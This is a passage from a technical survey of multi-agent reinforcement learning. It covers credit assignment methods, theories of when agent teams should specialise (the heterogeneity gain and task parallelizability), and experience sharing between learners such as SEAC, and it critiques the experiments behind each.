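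The team reward eventually led to the best arrangement, but it took about 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as difference rewards. In an easier version where only one night counted, it took five times as long as difference rewards. Equal splitting failed because a visitor's share on a night with x visitors is e^(−x/6), which is highest on the emptiest night, so the agents spread out to about 24 a night and overcrowded all seven. With difference rewards, the last visitor on a night with 24 people gets about −0.06, while one more visitor on a night that is already far too crowded does almost no further harm. The surplus agents therefore gather on one night and stay away from the others.

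In the bar example, an agent can work out its difference reward from the attendance on its own night. Usually, someone has to run a separate simulation for each agent or learn a model of the reward, and a learned model adds its own errors. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, point out that StarCraft, the strategy game they used, cannot easily be simulated this way. The default action can also be hard to choose. "Do nothing" makes sense for a cook, but a drone that does nothing may crash, and then almost any other action earns a large difference reward.

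Tasks with many steps cause a deeper problem, because an agent may get no credit for earlier work that made a later reward possible. Suppose cook A serves a soup that cook B filled with onions. If A had done nothing at that step, the team would have missed a reward of 20, so A gets 20. B's action at that step makes no difference, so B gets 0. B also got 0 for each onion, because the reward at those steps was 0 whatever B did. If A always does the serving, B has no reason to fetch onions. The one-step argument fails here because B's earlier actions changed the state in which both terms are calculated. Wolpert and Tumer's theory avoids this by removing everything the agent's actions affected, but the designer then has to know what they affected.

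### COMA's counterfactual baseline

COMA, the method that Foerster and colleagues proposed, replaces the immediate reward with the expected return and the default action with an average over the agent's own policy:

Aᵢ(s, **a**) = Q(s, **a**) − Σ πᵢ(a′|τᵢ) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′))

The sum runs over agent i's possible actions a′, and τᵢ is its history. Suppose that, given what B is doing, fetching a dish is worth 12 to the team and waiting is worth 4. If A fetches with probability 0.25, the baseline is 6, so the advantage is 6 for fetching and −2 for waiting. An agent now gets credit as soon as it puts an onion in the pot, because this raises the expected return.

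The comparison itself is older. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes it as the "aristocrat utility", the difference between an agent's actual action and its average action. It is awkward as a reward, because the reward changes whenever the policy does. In a policy gradient this does no harm. The baseline b doesn't depend on the action that agent i actually took, so its average effect on the update is

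Σ πᵢ(a′) ∇ log πᵢ(a′) b = b ∇ Σ πᵢ(a′) = b ∇1 = 0

A bad baseline therefore adds noise but no bias. An error in the first term, Q(s, **a**), does bias the update.

COMA needs no extra simulations and no default action, but it depends entirely on a learned critic. The critic takes the teammates' actions as input and outputs one value for each of agent i's actions. For five agents with ten actions each, that means 10 outputs instead of 100,000, one for each joint action. Most of the comparisons involve actions the agent didn't take, so the critic has to generalise from other episodes. When Foerster and colleagues replaced the counterfactual baseline with an ordinary state value V, the average win rate in a battle with five marines fell from 81% to 71%.

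Kuba and colleagues proved that, with exact critics, each agent's extra variance under COMA is at most (εB)² / (1 − γ²), without the factor n − 1. The remaining variance comes from the agent's own exploration, and COMA's baseline isn't the best one for reducing it. In their example, an agent has three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and values 2, 1 and 100. COMA's baseline is 11.7, close to the value of the common action. Rare actions cause much larger changes to the policy, so the best baseline gives them more weight and is about 43.7. Using it instead of COMA's baseline reduces the variance of the update from 1,015 to 673.

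Even with better credit assignment, agents at the equilibrium with a reward of 7 in the climbing game stay there, because COMA's advantage correctly reflects the penalty for switching alone. This is consistent with COMA's convergence proof, which guarantees only a local optimum.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory. Imagine the agents joining the team one at a time, and record how much each adds on arrival. An agent's Shapley value is its average addition over all possible orders:

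Φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every group C that doesn't include agent i, and v(C) is what that group would achieve. The values always add up to the whole team's result, and two agents that contribute equally get equal values. There are 128 such groups for each agent in a team of eight and more than 500,000 in a team of twenty, so practical methods sample a few of them. These methods also need a rule for what a missing agent does, which again means choosing a default action.

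### Two agents and a reward of 10

Suppose two agents both work and the team receives a reward of 10. Consider two tasks where this could happen, one that requires both agents to work and one where either agent alone would have been enough. In both tasks, idling is the default action, and the team receives nothing if both agents idle.

| Signal to each agent | Both needed | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|
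| Team reward | 10 | 10 |
| Difference reward | 10 | 0 |
| COMA advantage, if each works half the time | 5 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 5 |

The difference rewards add up to 20 when both agents are needed and 0 when either suffices. Unlike shares of a bonus, they are only a training signal, so they don't have to add up to the team's reward of 10. The zeros are useful because they show that either one of the agents could stop without loss. The Shapley value is 5 for each agent in both tasks, because it averages what an agent adds by arriving first and by arriving second. These amounts are 0 and 10 when both agents are needed, and 10 and 0 when either suffices.

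Suppose that, in the task where either agent suffices, agent B could instead do a second job alone that adds 3 to the total. If B switches, the team gets 13 instead of 10. B's difference reward rises from 0 to 3, so an agent trained to maximise its difference reward would switch. But B's Shapley value falls from 5 to 3, so an agent trained to maximise its Shapley value would keep doing redundant work.

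An agent's fair share of the present result is a poor guide to what it should do next. In the task that needs both agents, suppose the second job is worth 6. If B leaves for that job, the team's total falls from 10 to 6. B's difference reward also falls from 10 to 6, so B stays if it is trained on that reward. If B is trained on its Shapley value, which rises from 5 to 6, it leaves even though the team's total falls.

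Difference rewards can also fail in the task where either agent suffices, because both agents might learn that they are redundant and leave at the same moment. The two cooks who kept swapping directions had the same problem, and small steps or taking turns would help here too.

### Shapley credit from past interactions

Because of such problems, it makes sense to keep the team's signal alongside any Shapley estimate. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called HIS, which it compares to a base salary plus a performance bonus. The agents split half of the team's value equally and the other half according to their Shapley values. In the algorithm itself, each agent's update has one term for the team's value and another for the agent's Shapley estimate. The second term uses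 actions from stored past episodes and makes those with high estimates more probable.

HIS estimates a Shapley value from a few randomly chosen groups of agents, two per estimate in the robot-hand tasks. To value a group, it masks the other agents' actions in the critic's input. Ding and colleagues train the critic on complete teams, so its values for partial teams are extrapolations that the training doesn't directly correct.

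They tested HIS on 21 tasks with five random seeds each. Nine involved manipulation with two robot hands, nine involved simulated bodies with different agents controlling different joints, and three used a simple two-dimensional world. HIS performed best on all 21, ahead of HAPPO, HATRPO and MAPPO among others. On three tasks they also removed parts of the method. Performance dropped when they replaced the Shapley term with the team's value, and also when they used only Shapley values. The agents failed to learn when newly sampled actions replaced the stored ones. These tests support combining Shapley values with the team's value, but they don't show that the Shapley estimates were accurate.

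The theory behind HIS is weaker, so the case for it rests on the experiments. The theory covers only convex games, where for any two groups C and D, v(C ∪ D) + v(C ∩ D) is at least v(C) + v(D). A task where either agent alone can earn the full reward of 10 is not convex, because 10 + 0 is less than 10 + 10. Ding and colleagues also state that in a convex game, no group would earn more on its own than under their split. This fails when one agent earns 10 alone and the other never adds anything. That game is convex, but the first agent gets only 2.5 + 5 = 7.5.

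### Value factorisation

Value factorisation doesn't calculate contributions at all. Each agent has a network for its own value Qᵢ(τᵢ, aᵢ), and Sunehag and colleagues' value-decomposition networks, or VDN, add these values up:

Q_team = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

Q-learning then uses the team reward to correct Q_team, and this correction updates each agent's network. Because Q_team is the sum of the agents' values, it is largest when every agent picks its highest-valued action. Ten cooks with six actions each can therefore find the best joint action by looking at 60 values instead of about 60 million.

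The general requirement is called the individual-global-max condition, or IGM. The individually best actions must together form the jointly best action:

argmax Q_team(**a**) = (argmax Q₁(a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(aₙ))

A sum satisfies IGM, but so do many other combinations. QMIX, by Rashid and colleagues, uses a mixing network that can bend and weight the individual values differently in each state, as long as the team value never falls when an individual value rises:

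∂Q_team / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

QMIX can represent both tasks from the example exactly, since "both needed" is a minimum and "either suffices" is a maximum. VDN can represent neither exactly, although its closest fit to each task still favours working. The individual values are not shares of the result in either method. In VDN, for example, adding 5 to Q₁ and subtracting 5 from Q₂ leaves the total unchanged.

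Monotonic mixing fails when the best action for one agent depends on what another does. The two cooks on the circular path are an example:

| | B clockwise | B anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| **A clockwise** | 10 | 0 |
| **A anticlockwise** | 0 | 10 |

If Q_A is higher for clockwise, the team value for clockwise must be at least as high as for anticlockwise, whatever B does. This holds in the first column but not in the second. If Q_A is higher for anticlockwise, the reverse must hold, and it fails in the first column. If the two are equal, the team values must also be equal, but they differ in both columns. So no choice of individual values can reproduce this table.

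The team may still act well, because it only needs the best cell to get the highest value. A monotonic function can assign 10 to the cell where both cooks go clockwise and about 3.3 to the other three, so the cooks will go clockwise. Both methods do worse in the climbing game. If all nine cells come up equally often, VDN's closest fit for each cell is its row average plus its column average minus the overall average. That gives 8.8 for c–c, where the true reward is 5, and −9.2 for a–a, where the true reward is 11. The closest monotonic fit also peaks at c–c. The same averages mislead independent learners, so centralised training alone doesn't remove relative overgeneralisation.

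Factorisation avoids extra simulations and default actions, but it restricts what the team value can look like. Some methods, such as FACMAC, drop this restriction. FACMAC trains separate policies with a factored critic, and because the policies choose the actions, the critic doesn't have to satisfy IGM.

### Local rewards and dependence graphs

Sometimes the environment already shows who earned what, and adding the rewards together throws this information away. If each agent learns only from its own reward, though, it has no reason to help the others. Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, look for something in between: agent j should count agent i's reward, but only from the moment when j's present action could affect it. Their gradient for agent j with respect to agent i's reward is proportional to the average of

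∇ log πⱼ(aⱼ|sⱼ) · Σ γᵏ rᵢ(k), summed over steps k ≥ Tⱼᵢ

Tⱼᵢ is the first step at which j's action could affect i through a chain of interactions. If robots j and i are at opposite ends of a warehouse and can't influence each other for 20 steps, j's gradient leaves out i's rewards for those 20 steps. Those rewards contribute nothing to the gradient on average, so omitting them removes only noise. If every agent affects every other immediately, the formula becomes the ordinary team gradient.

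The agents usually have to learn the graph of who affects whom. Le and Ta train one network to predict agent j's action from j's state, and another to predict it from j's state together with agent i's state before and after the action. If the extra information reduces the uncertainty about j's action by more than about 10%, they conclude that j affects i.

They tested this on six scenarios of level-based foraging, a grid world where agents collect food and sometimes have to do it together. The scores are averages over the middle half of the results:

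| | Own rewards only | Summed rewards | Dependence graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| MAPPO | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The learned graph did almost as well as one that Le and Ta built by hand from the distances between agents. On SMAClite, a lightweight set of StarCraft-style battles, it brought no improvement. The procedure assumes that an agent can tell from its own state which others might affect it, which fails if another agent can arrive from outside its view. It looks for the effects of actions and can miss the effects of positions. It also needs individual rewards. If the environment supplies only a single team reward, the agents can split it equally, but then they all get the same credit whatever each one contributed.

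### Contribution rankings from multimodal models

A model trained on text and images can supply information that the reward lacks. In Wang, Zhao and colleagues' *MARS-RA* (2026), a multimodal model looks at the camera images of two robots, reads a description of the task and decides which robot is contributing more. It compares every pair in both orders, because such models can favour whichever image comes first. The method then fits a score cᵢ to each robot so that the probability of i beating j is

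e^(cᵢ) / (e^(cᵢ) + e^(cⱼ))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn the results of matches into ratings. A further step rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. The rescaled score ψᵢ enters the reward as a change over time:

new reward = team reward + ρ [ γψᵢ(next step) − ψᵢ(this step) ]

The weight ρ sets the strength of the extra reward. When the discounted extra rewards of an episode are added up, all the terms cancel except the starting score, because ψ is zero at the end. The extra reward can therefore speed up or slow down learning, but in a fixed environment it doesn't change which policy is best. This matters because the judgements are often wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with a detailed hand-written reward in 70% of comparisons and GPT-5.1 in 72%, while three smaller Qwen models agreed in 43% to 52%.

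Wang and colleagues built three tasks in which robots see only through their own cameras, drop out when their batteries run down, and receive a reward only at the end. The table gives success rates after 50 million steps:

| | MAPPO alone | With rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Two robots pass through a gate | 2% | 52% |
| Three robots herd sheep | 6% | 68% |
| Four robots collect balls | 3% | 46% |

Learning was less stable on these tasks when the model scored each robot directly, although in the five Overcooked kitchens direct scoring worked about as well as ranking. Much of the gain over MAPPO may come simply from having a signal before the end of the episode, since MAPPO alone hardly ever succeeded.

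The rankings also differ from a difference reward because two robots that contribute equally should tie and score 0.5 each, whether both are essential or one is redundant. The method can't score work that leaves no visible trace, and most of its errors occurred when both robots were facing a wall. Training took 30 hours instead of 16, but the finished policies run without the multimodal model. After training in a scanned copy of a real room, with a small Qwen model as the judge, two physical robots got through the gate without a collision in 16 of 25 attempts.

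## When dividing the work pays: two theories and their tests

Good credit assignment helps agents learn whatever earns the team the most reward, but a designer can't use it to tell whether the agents should end up in different roles. Two cooks should split the jobs in some kitchens and each make whole soups alone in others. Two recent theories are meant to predict which arrangement is better, one from the formula for the team reward and the other from the places where agents get in each other's way.

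### Efforts, scores and the heterogeneity gain

Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, consider N agents and M tasks. Each agent has one unit of effort, and rᵢⱼ is the amount that agent i spends on task j. Together these numbers form the effort matrix, which has one row per agent and one column per task. An inner function T turns each column into a score for that task, and an outer function U turns the scores into the team reward:

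R = U(T(column 1), …, T(column M))

Neither function depends on the order of its inputs or decreases when an input increases. The designer decides what counts as effort, which for a robot might be how close it is to a goal.

In a homogeneous team, all rows of the effort matrix are equal. The heterogeneity gain is the highest reward possible with any effort matrix minus the highest reward possible with equal rows.

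Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort to divide between two tasks. Each task needs only one worker, and the team needs both done. A natural choice is to score each task by the largest effort any agent puts into it and to make the reward the lower of the two scores. If each agent puts all its effort into a different task, both scores are 1 and the reward is 1. If both agents put c into task 1 and 1 − c into task 2, the scores are c and 1 − c, so the reward is at most 0.5. Specialising therefore gains 0.5 over the best identical behaviour. If a task's score is instead the mean effort, two specialists get 0.5 on each task, but so do two identical agents who divide their effort equally, and specialising gains nothing.

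The answer can change if agents can't divide their effort. Identical agents then have to pick the same task, which leaves the other one undone. These are the gains for two agents and two tasks:

| Outer function | Inner function | Divisible effort | All-or-nothing effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Maximum | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mean | Maximum | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | Mean | 0 | 0.5 |

The gain is zero for the other six combinations of minimum, mean and maximum. The definition does not allow identical agents to choose tasks at random. If each tossed a coin to choose, they would cover both tasks half the time and earn 0.5 on average under the reward in the top row. Allowing this would reduce the gain in that row from 1 to 0.5.

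### The curvature theorems

The key property of T is how it changes when the team concentrates the same total effort in fewer agents. For example, the efforts (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) have the same total and mean, but the unequal pair has a higher maximum and a lower minimum. A function is Schur-convex if making its inputs more unequal, with the total fixed, never lowers it, and Schur-concave if doing so never raises it. The mean is both. Here, "more unequal" means that, for every k, the k largest inputs add up to at least as much as before.

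Amir and colleagues proved three main results for divisible effort, with at least two agents and two tasks:

- If T is Schur-concave for every task, the gain is zero.
- If T is strictly Schur-convex for every task and U rises whenever any score rises, the gain is positive, unless the only way for identical agents to do their best is to put all their effort into one task.
- If the task scores always add up to the same total, are never negative and are zero for a task that nobody works on, then a strictly Schur-convex U makes the gain zero.

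The proofs mostly consist of rearranging effort. Suppose four identical agents each spend three quarters of their effort on task 1 and the rest on task 2. Three agents could instead work only on task 1 and the fourth only on task 2, with the same total effort on each task. If T is strictly Schur-convex, this change raises both scores. If T is Schur-concave, the reverse rearrangement, from any division of labour to identical agents, never lowers a score. In the third result, the best plan is to put all effort into one task, which identical agents can do.

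The exception in the second result matters in practice. Suppose each task's score is the sum of squared efforts, which is strictly Schur-convex, and the team reward is the sum of the scores. Two specialists on different tasks earn 1 + 1 = 2, but two agents who both work only on task 1 also earn 2, so dividing the work brings no gain. If the reward is instead the sum of the scores' square roots, the specialists still earn 2, while identical agents earn at most √2 ≈ 1.41, because the square root makes a second worker on the same task less valuable. The usual way to get a positive gain is to combine a convex function within each task with a concave one across tasks.

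The second result doesn't cover the minimum, because the minimum doesn't rise when only the higher score rises. Amir and colleagues therefore calculated the gains for the combinations of minimum, mean and maximum one by one.

They also applied the theory to level-based foraging, where Le and Ta tested their dependence graphs. A group can collect a piece of food if the total skill on its square is high enough. Because only the total matters, dividing the work would give no gain if agents could split their effort between items. But an agent can't stand on two squares at once. If four equally skilled agents face several items that each require two of them, agents that behave identically all go to the same item, while two pairs can collect two.

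### Tests with learning agents

To test the theory, Amir and colleagues trained teams with MAPPO, once with a separate network for each agent and once with a single shared network. They measured the gain as the difference in reward. In their matrix games, the agents observe nothing and choose their efforts once. With four agents, four tasks and all-or-nothing effort, the learned gains matched the predictions for all nine combinations of inner and outer functions. With divisible effort, the predicted gain is 0.75 when the inner function is the maximum and the outer function is either the minimum or the mean. The trained teams reached 0.69 with the minimum and 0.72 with the mean.

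The other tests involved movement over many steps. In Multi-goal-capture, two agents move towards two goals, and their effort is divisible because it depends on their relative distance from each goal. In Tag, two agents chase two scripted runners around obstacles, and a chaser's effort on a runner is 1 if it has caught that runner and 0 otherwise. In Football, one agent should go to the ball and the other should block an opponent. The table gives the gains, with the standard deviation across six to nine runs.

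| Outer, inner | Multi-goal-capture | Tag | Football |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, maximum | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 3.47 ± 0.23 | 1.76 ± 0.72 |
| Mean, maximum | 0.12 ± 0.09 | 0.36 ± 1.44 | 1.18 ± 0.11 |
| Minimum, mean | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 1.68 ± 0.24 | – |
| Mean, mean | 0.00 ± 0.00 | −0.02 ± 0.06 | 0.01 ± 0.07 |

The third row is the most convincing, because the theory predicts no gain there for divisible effort and a positive gain for all-or-nothing effort. The 0.36 in Tag has the predicted sign, but the runs varied too much to confirm the theory strongly. In Football, Amir and colleagues added their reward to an ordinary football reward that the theory doesn't cover, so its success there is encouraging, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

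In a larger game of Tag with eight chasers and three runners, the measured gains for the three control rewards were negative, between about −0.2 and −3.7. The true gain can't be negative, because agents that are free to differ can also behave identically. But separate networks have to learn the same behaviour several times over, and they hadn't finished when training stopped. A measured gain therefore reflects both the value of different behaviour and the slower learning of separate networks.

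The measured gain also depends on how much the agents with a shared network can see. In Multi-goal-capture with the minimum–maximum reward, Amir and colleagues gave the agents a sensor that detects others nearby. As they increased its range from 0 to 0.35, the gain shrank and eventually disappeared. The agents still had to go to different goals, but with richer observations one network could send them there. So a positive gain in the theory is a reason to want different behaviour, and not necessarily a reason to pay for separate networks. (How networks learn roles is a subject for a later section.)

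### Searching for rewards that favour specialists

Amir and colleagues also used an algorithm called Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search (HetGPS) to search for environments that widen the gap in returns between a team with separate networks and a team with a shared network. It trains both teams in the same environment and regularly adjusts the environment's parameters to increase the gap. The simulator is differentiable, so the algorithm can calculate how a small change in those parameters would affect the gap.

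They let it adjust the reward in Multi-goal-capture. One version used softmax aggregators, which are weighted averages where an effort r has a weight proportional to e^(tr). At t = 0 this is the ordinary mean, while a large positive t gives nearly the maximum and a large negative t nearly the minimum. For an equal number of agents and tasks, the gain is zero if the inner t is zero or less. If the inner t is positive and the outer one is zero or less, the gain is at least

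e^t / (e^t + N − 1) − 1/N

With two agents and t = 2, that is about 0.38.

HetGPS started from plain means and raised the inner parameter while lowering the outer one, in line with the theory. It did the same with a second family of functions, and also when it started from the worst arrangement, with the inner parameter at −5 and the outer at 5. This is good evidence that the search works and that the theory extends to agents that move. But the search covered only rewards that the theory already describes, so it couldn't have shown that a narrow corridor makes specialists useful. Amir and colleagues list the effect of an environment's dynamics as an open question.

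### Speed-up and bottlenecks

Corridors and shared tools are the starting point of Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*. They adapted Amdahl's law, a 1967 rule about computers. If a program can spread a fraction f of its work over several processors and that part runs s times faster, the whole program runs faster by a factor of

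S = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

If f is 0.9, two processors give a speed-up of 1.82, and no number of processors can give more than 10.

In the version for teams, f(i) is the share of time that subtask i takes, and Bᵢ is the number of agents that can do it at once. Adding the Nth agent speeds up the subtask by sᵢ = min(N, Bᵢ) / min(N − 1, Bᵢ), and the whole task by

S = 1 / Σ [f(i)/sᵢ]

Mieczkowski and colleagues call S the task parallelizability. It estimates how much a team gains if a new agent does the whole task alongside the others. When S is low, generalists add little and the agents should specialise.

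Suppose two agents share a task with two subtasks, each of which takes up half the time when one agent works alone. If only one agent at a time can do the first subtask, its speed-up is 1, while the second subtask's is 2. The overall speed-up is 1/(0.5 + 0.25) = 1.33, compared with 2 without the bottleneck.

Two specialists could reach a speed-up of 2 here, rather than 1.33. If one always does the first subtask and the other always does the second, they finish products twice as fast as one agent once both are busy. Generalists can match this if one uses the pot while the other does the second subtask, and then they swap. The formula misses this because it assumes the subtasks are done in sequence, with no overlap, a limitation that Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge. The 1.33 figure therefore applies only to generalists who move through the subtasks together.

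Specialists depend on an even split of the work. If one subtask takes three quarters of the time and there is no bottleneck, the busier of two specialists limits the speed-up to 1.33, while two generalists still reach 2.

### Measuring specialisation in Overcooked

To test the formula, Mieczkowski and colleagues needed a number for how specialised two cooks are. They counted how often each cook performed seven actions, such as picking up an onion or serving a soup, and converted the counts into proportions Pᵢ(a). They then calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence, or JSD. If M(a) is the average of the two cooks' proportions, it is

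JSD = ½ Σ P₁(a) log₂[P₁(a)/M(a)] + ½ Σ P₂(a) log₂[P₂(a)/M(a)]

The JSD is 0 if both cooks perform the actions in the same proportions and 1 if they have no action in common. The scale isn't linear. With only two actions, if one cook splits them 75 to 25 and the other 25 to 75, the JSD is 0.19. The split has to reach about 89 to 11 before the JSD passes 0.5, the threshold that Mieczkowski and colleagues use for specialists. The measure also doesn't account for timing, so two cooks who swap jobs after every soup look like perfect generalists.

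The formula's inputs come from the kitchen's layout. Path lengths give the share of time for each subtask, with 10 steps for cooking. The number of pots and other stations and the presence of narrow passages limit how many cooks can do a subtask at once. The method identifies narrow passages by counting the shortest paths that run through them.

The first experiment covered 3,200 kitchens, with 14 floor plans, five recipes and varying numbers and positions of stations. In each kitchen, two agents trained with PPO five times, and the analysis used the run with the highest reward. About 75% of the resulting teams were specialists, and nearly half had a JSD above 0.9. The average JSD was 0.77 with one pot and 0.57 with two, but the total number of stations made no significant difference. Predicted speed-up and JSD had a moderate correlation in the expected direction (−0.49). The correlation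 ranged from −0.70 to −0.24 across floor plans and wasn't significant in three of them.

A classifier based on the predicted speed-up sorted teams into specialists and generalists with 74% accuracy. Since about 75% of teams were specialists, always guessing "specialist" would have done about as well. The prediction is still informative, because the classifier's scores imply that it found roughly 72% of the specialist teams and 78% of the generalist ones. But more than half of the teams it labelled generalists were specialists.

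Larger kitchens also had more specialised teams, so the second experiment fixed the grid at 5 × 5. It used six floor plans, one or two pots, four arrangements of the stations and three recipes, with ten runs each. The correlation strengthened to −0.67 and the accuracy rose to 91%, even though specialists now made up only 58% of teams. The published scores match ten correct answers out of eleven, so the test set was probably small. Much of the effect came from the number of pots, as the average JSD was 0.68 with one pot and 0.28 with two. The floor plan with a long divider averaged 0.75, while the other five averaged between 0.30 and 0.40.

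### Specialists where generalists would be faster

The third experiment compared seven sizes of a kitchen, enlarged with empty space that did not change the best strategy. For three-onion soup, the best strategy was for both cooks to do everything, which gives a JSD of 0. When the cooks could walk around in the added space, the average JSD rose from 0.31 in the smallest kitchen to 0.75 in the largest, and the average reward fell from 13.7 to 6.7. Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest that specialising is easier to learn, because a specialist has to learn fewer routes and stations, and that agents settle for it when finding the better strategy would take too much exploration.

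In another version, the cooks couldn't reach the added space, so only the size of their input grew. Mieczkowski and colleagues conclude that agents specialised more here as well, but their statistics don't support a steady increase, since the correlation between size and JSD for three-onion soup was −0.04. All six larger kitchens had a higher average JSD than the smallest one, but JSD showed no trend with size, and some of these averages rest on only five runs. The evidence that larger state spaces cause specialisation is therefore much stronger when the agents can explore the added space. For one-onion soup, JSD also rose with the explorable area, but the reward neither clearly rose nor fell.

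Specialisation in a trained team is thus poor evidence that specialisation was useful. The correlations in the first two experiments show that agents specialise more where generalists have less to gain according to the formula, but they do not show that specialists scored higher than generalists would have in the same kitchen. Testing that would take two more sets of training runs per kitchen, one in which every cook must do every job and one in which no two cooks may do the same job. The heterogeneity gain does compare rewards, but in practice it compares those earned by different types of network, so the complications about learning speed and observations described above apply.

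### What each theory holds fixed

Both theories assume equally able agents. If one cook chops twice as fast as the other, dividing the work may help even when there are plenty of pots and the curvature of the reward doesn't favour specialising. Both theories also leave out the time and effort of switching between subtasks. The curvature theorems concern a single allocation of effort, and the speed-up formula assumes that switching takes no time. In practice, a cook who has to wash and change tools between jobs has another reason to specialise. Finally, to apply either theory, a designer must already know the tasks and be able to measure the effort or time that goes into them, which is often difficult.

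The choice of tasks can even determine whether a team counts as specialised. If two cooks in an open kitchen each make soup at a separate pot, the JSD is 0, so they are generalists by Mieczkowski and colleagues' measure. But if the tasks in an effort matrix are "fill pot 1" and "fill pot 2", the cooks' rows don't overlap and the team is maximally heterogeneous. The theories don't conflict over what the cooks should do, because one is about whether agents should do different things at the same moment and the other is about whether they should do different kinds of work over a whole episode.

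In Overcooked, a soup is worth 20 whoever makes it, so it is mainly the pots and passages that push players towards lasting roles. The bottleneck theory is therefore more useful there, and its experiments partly answer the question about dynamics that Amir and colleagues left open. *Resource bottlenecks determine when human and machine teams decide to specialise* (2026) reports seven further experiments with pairs of people and pairs of trained agents. The human pairs' behaviour closely matched the predicted effect of bottlenecks. The trained agents mostly reached similar solutions. Biases in their training explained some of the differences, and in other cases the agents got around a bottleneck through precise timing that human pairs couldn't manage.

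## Experiments in which teammates share experience and advice

When two cooks both make whole soups, each should be able to learn from the other's attempts. Experiments on such sharing go back to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Independent vs. Cooperative Agents* (Tan, 1993), which had hunters chase prey on a grid and varied what information they exchanged.

### Hunters on a grid

Tan's grid had 10 × 10 squares. The prey moved at random, and each hunter used Q-learning to choose between moving up, down, left and right. A hunter received a reward of 1 for catching a prey and −0.1 for every other move. Each hunter could see only the nearest prey within a limited range. With a range of 4, it had 82 possible observations, one for each square of a 9 × 9 area and one for an empty view. At that range, a learning hunter took about 25 steps to catch a prey, compared with 123 for a hunter that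 moved at random. When two hunters learned independently on the same grid, one of them caught the prey after about 12 steps.

In one experiment, two hunters told each other what they saw at every step. After training with a visual range of 4, they needed 8.8 steps on average to catch the prey, while independent hunters needed 11.5. But with a range of 2, sharing slowed training, raising the average during training from 20.4 steps to 25.2. Tan's explanation is that a short-sighted hunter couldn't stay with the prey long enough for its partner to learn to catch up.

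The hunters could also exchange episodes. Whenever one caught a prey, it sent a record of the whole chase to the other, which replayed it to update its own Q-table. Alternatively, the hunters could use one common Q-table or average their two tables every 10, 50 or 200 steps. All of these methods sped up early training, and none was clearly better than the rest, but none improved final performance. Records from an expert that always took the shortest path to the prey helped more than records from a fellow learner.

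In a harder version, a capture required both hunters to be on or next to the prey's square. With two prey on the grid, independent hunters often chased different ones, and their average stayed around 100 steps. Hunters that could see each other eventually did much better, but they started slowly because each had to learn how to act on 6,724 (82 × 82) possible observations instead of 82. Hunters that also reported what they saw started even more slowly but eventually performed best.

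Tan tested the exchange of episodes only on the easier task, where either hunter could catch the prey alone. The results therefore don't show whether, when a capture takes two hunters, a record of what one did helps the other learn its own part.

### Why a teammate's record can mislead

In the earlier example, a cook earns 10 for waiting by the pot if the partner brings the onions. Suppose cook B brings them 90% of the time and cook A only 20%. In A's records, waiting earns 9 on average. If B learns from those records, B will also expect 9, but waiting is worth only 2 to B because B's partner is A. Any team of two has this mismatch, since A's records all come from working with B, while B's partner is always A.

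The policy that produced the records also matters. A policy-gradient update averages over the actions the learning agent would take, but A's records contain the actions A took. One-step Q-learning avoids this problem because its target uses the best next action regardless of what A did next, though it doesn't avoid the mismatch between partners.

An accurate record can also be unhelpful. If B learns from A that fetching a dish earns a high reward, both cooks may fetch a dish for the same soup. If the cooks have entirely different tasks, they may do better to exchange learned skills than raw records.

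### Shared experience actor-critic

Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let every agent learn from every teammate's latest experience, with a correction for the difference in policies. Their method, SEAC, gives each agent its own actor and critic. For a step that agent k experienced, agent i calculates

δᵢ(k) = rₖ + γVᵢ(oₖ′) − Vᵢ(oₖ)

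The reward rₖ and the observations oₖ and oₖ′ come from k's record, but Vᵢ is agent i's own critic. The result estimates how much better k's action turned out than agent i would have expected. Agent i then minimises the loss

Lᵢ = −log πᵢ(aᵢ|oᵢ) δᵢ(i) − λ Σ wᵢₖ log πᵢ(aₖ|oₖ) δᵢ(k)

where the sum runs over the teammates k and

wᵢₖ = πᵢ(aₖ|oₖ) / πₖ(aₖ|oₖ)

The part before the sum is ordinary actor-critic learning from agent i's own experience, and the sum applies the same rule to actions that teammates took. The importance weight wᵢₖ is the probability that agent i would take an action divided by the probability that teammate k would. If k takes it with probability 0.5 and i would take it with probability 0.1, the weight is 0.2. Over many records, each action then has about as much influence as it would have had if agent i had been choosing. The constant λ sets the influence of teammates' experience,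 and λ = 0 gives independent learning. Christianos and colleagues used λ = 1 and found similar results over a wide range of values.

The critic learns from the same records, with the same weights:

[Vᵢ(oᵢ) − (rᵢ + γVᵢ(oᵢ′))]² + λ Σ wᵢₖ [Vᵢ(oₖ) − (rₖ + γVᵢ(oₖ′))]²

These weights correct for the choices of the agent whose record is used but not for those of its partners, so cook B would still overestimate the value of waiting by the pot. The derivation avoids this problem by assuming that each agent's reward depends only on its own action. It also assumes that the agents are interchangeable, so that swapping two of them leaves the rewards and the dynamics unchanged. The assumption about rewards is false in any task that needs two agents at once, so the case for SEAC in such tasks has to come from experiments.

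### What SEAC gained

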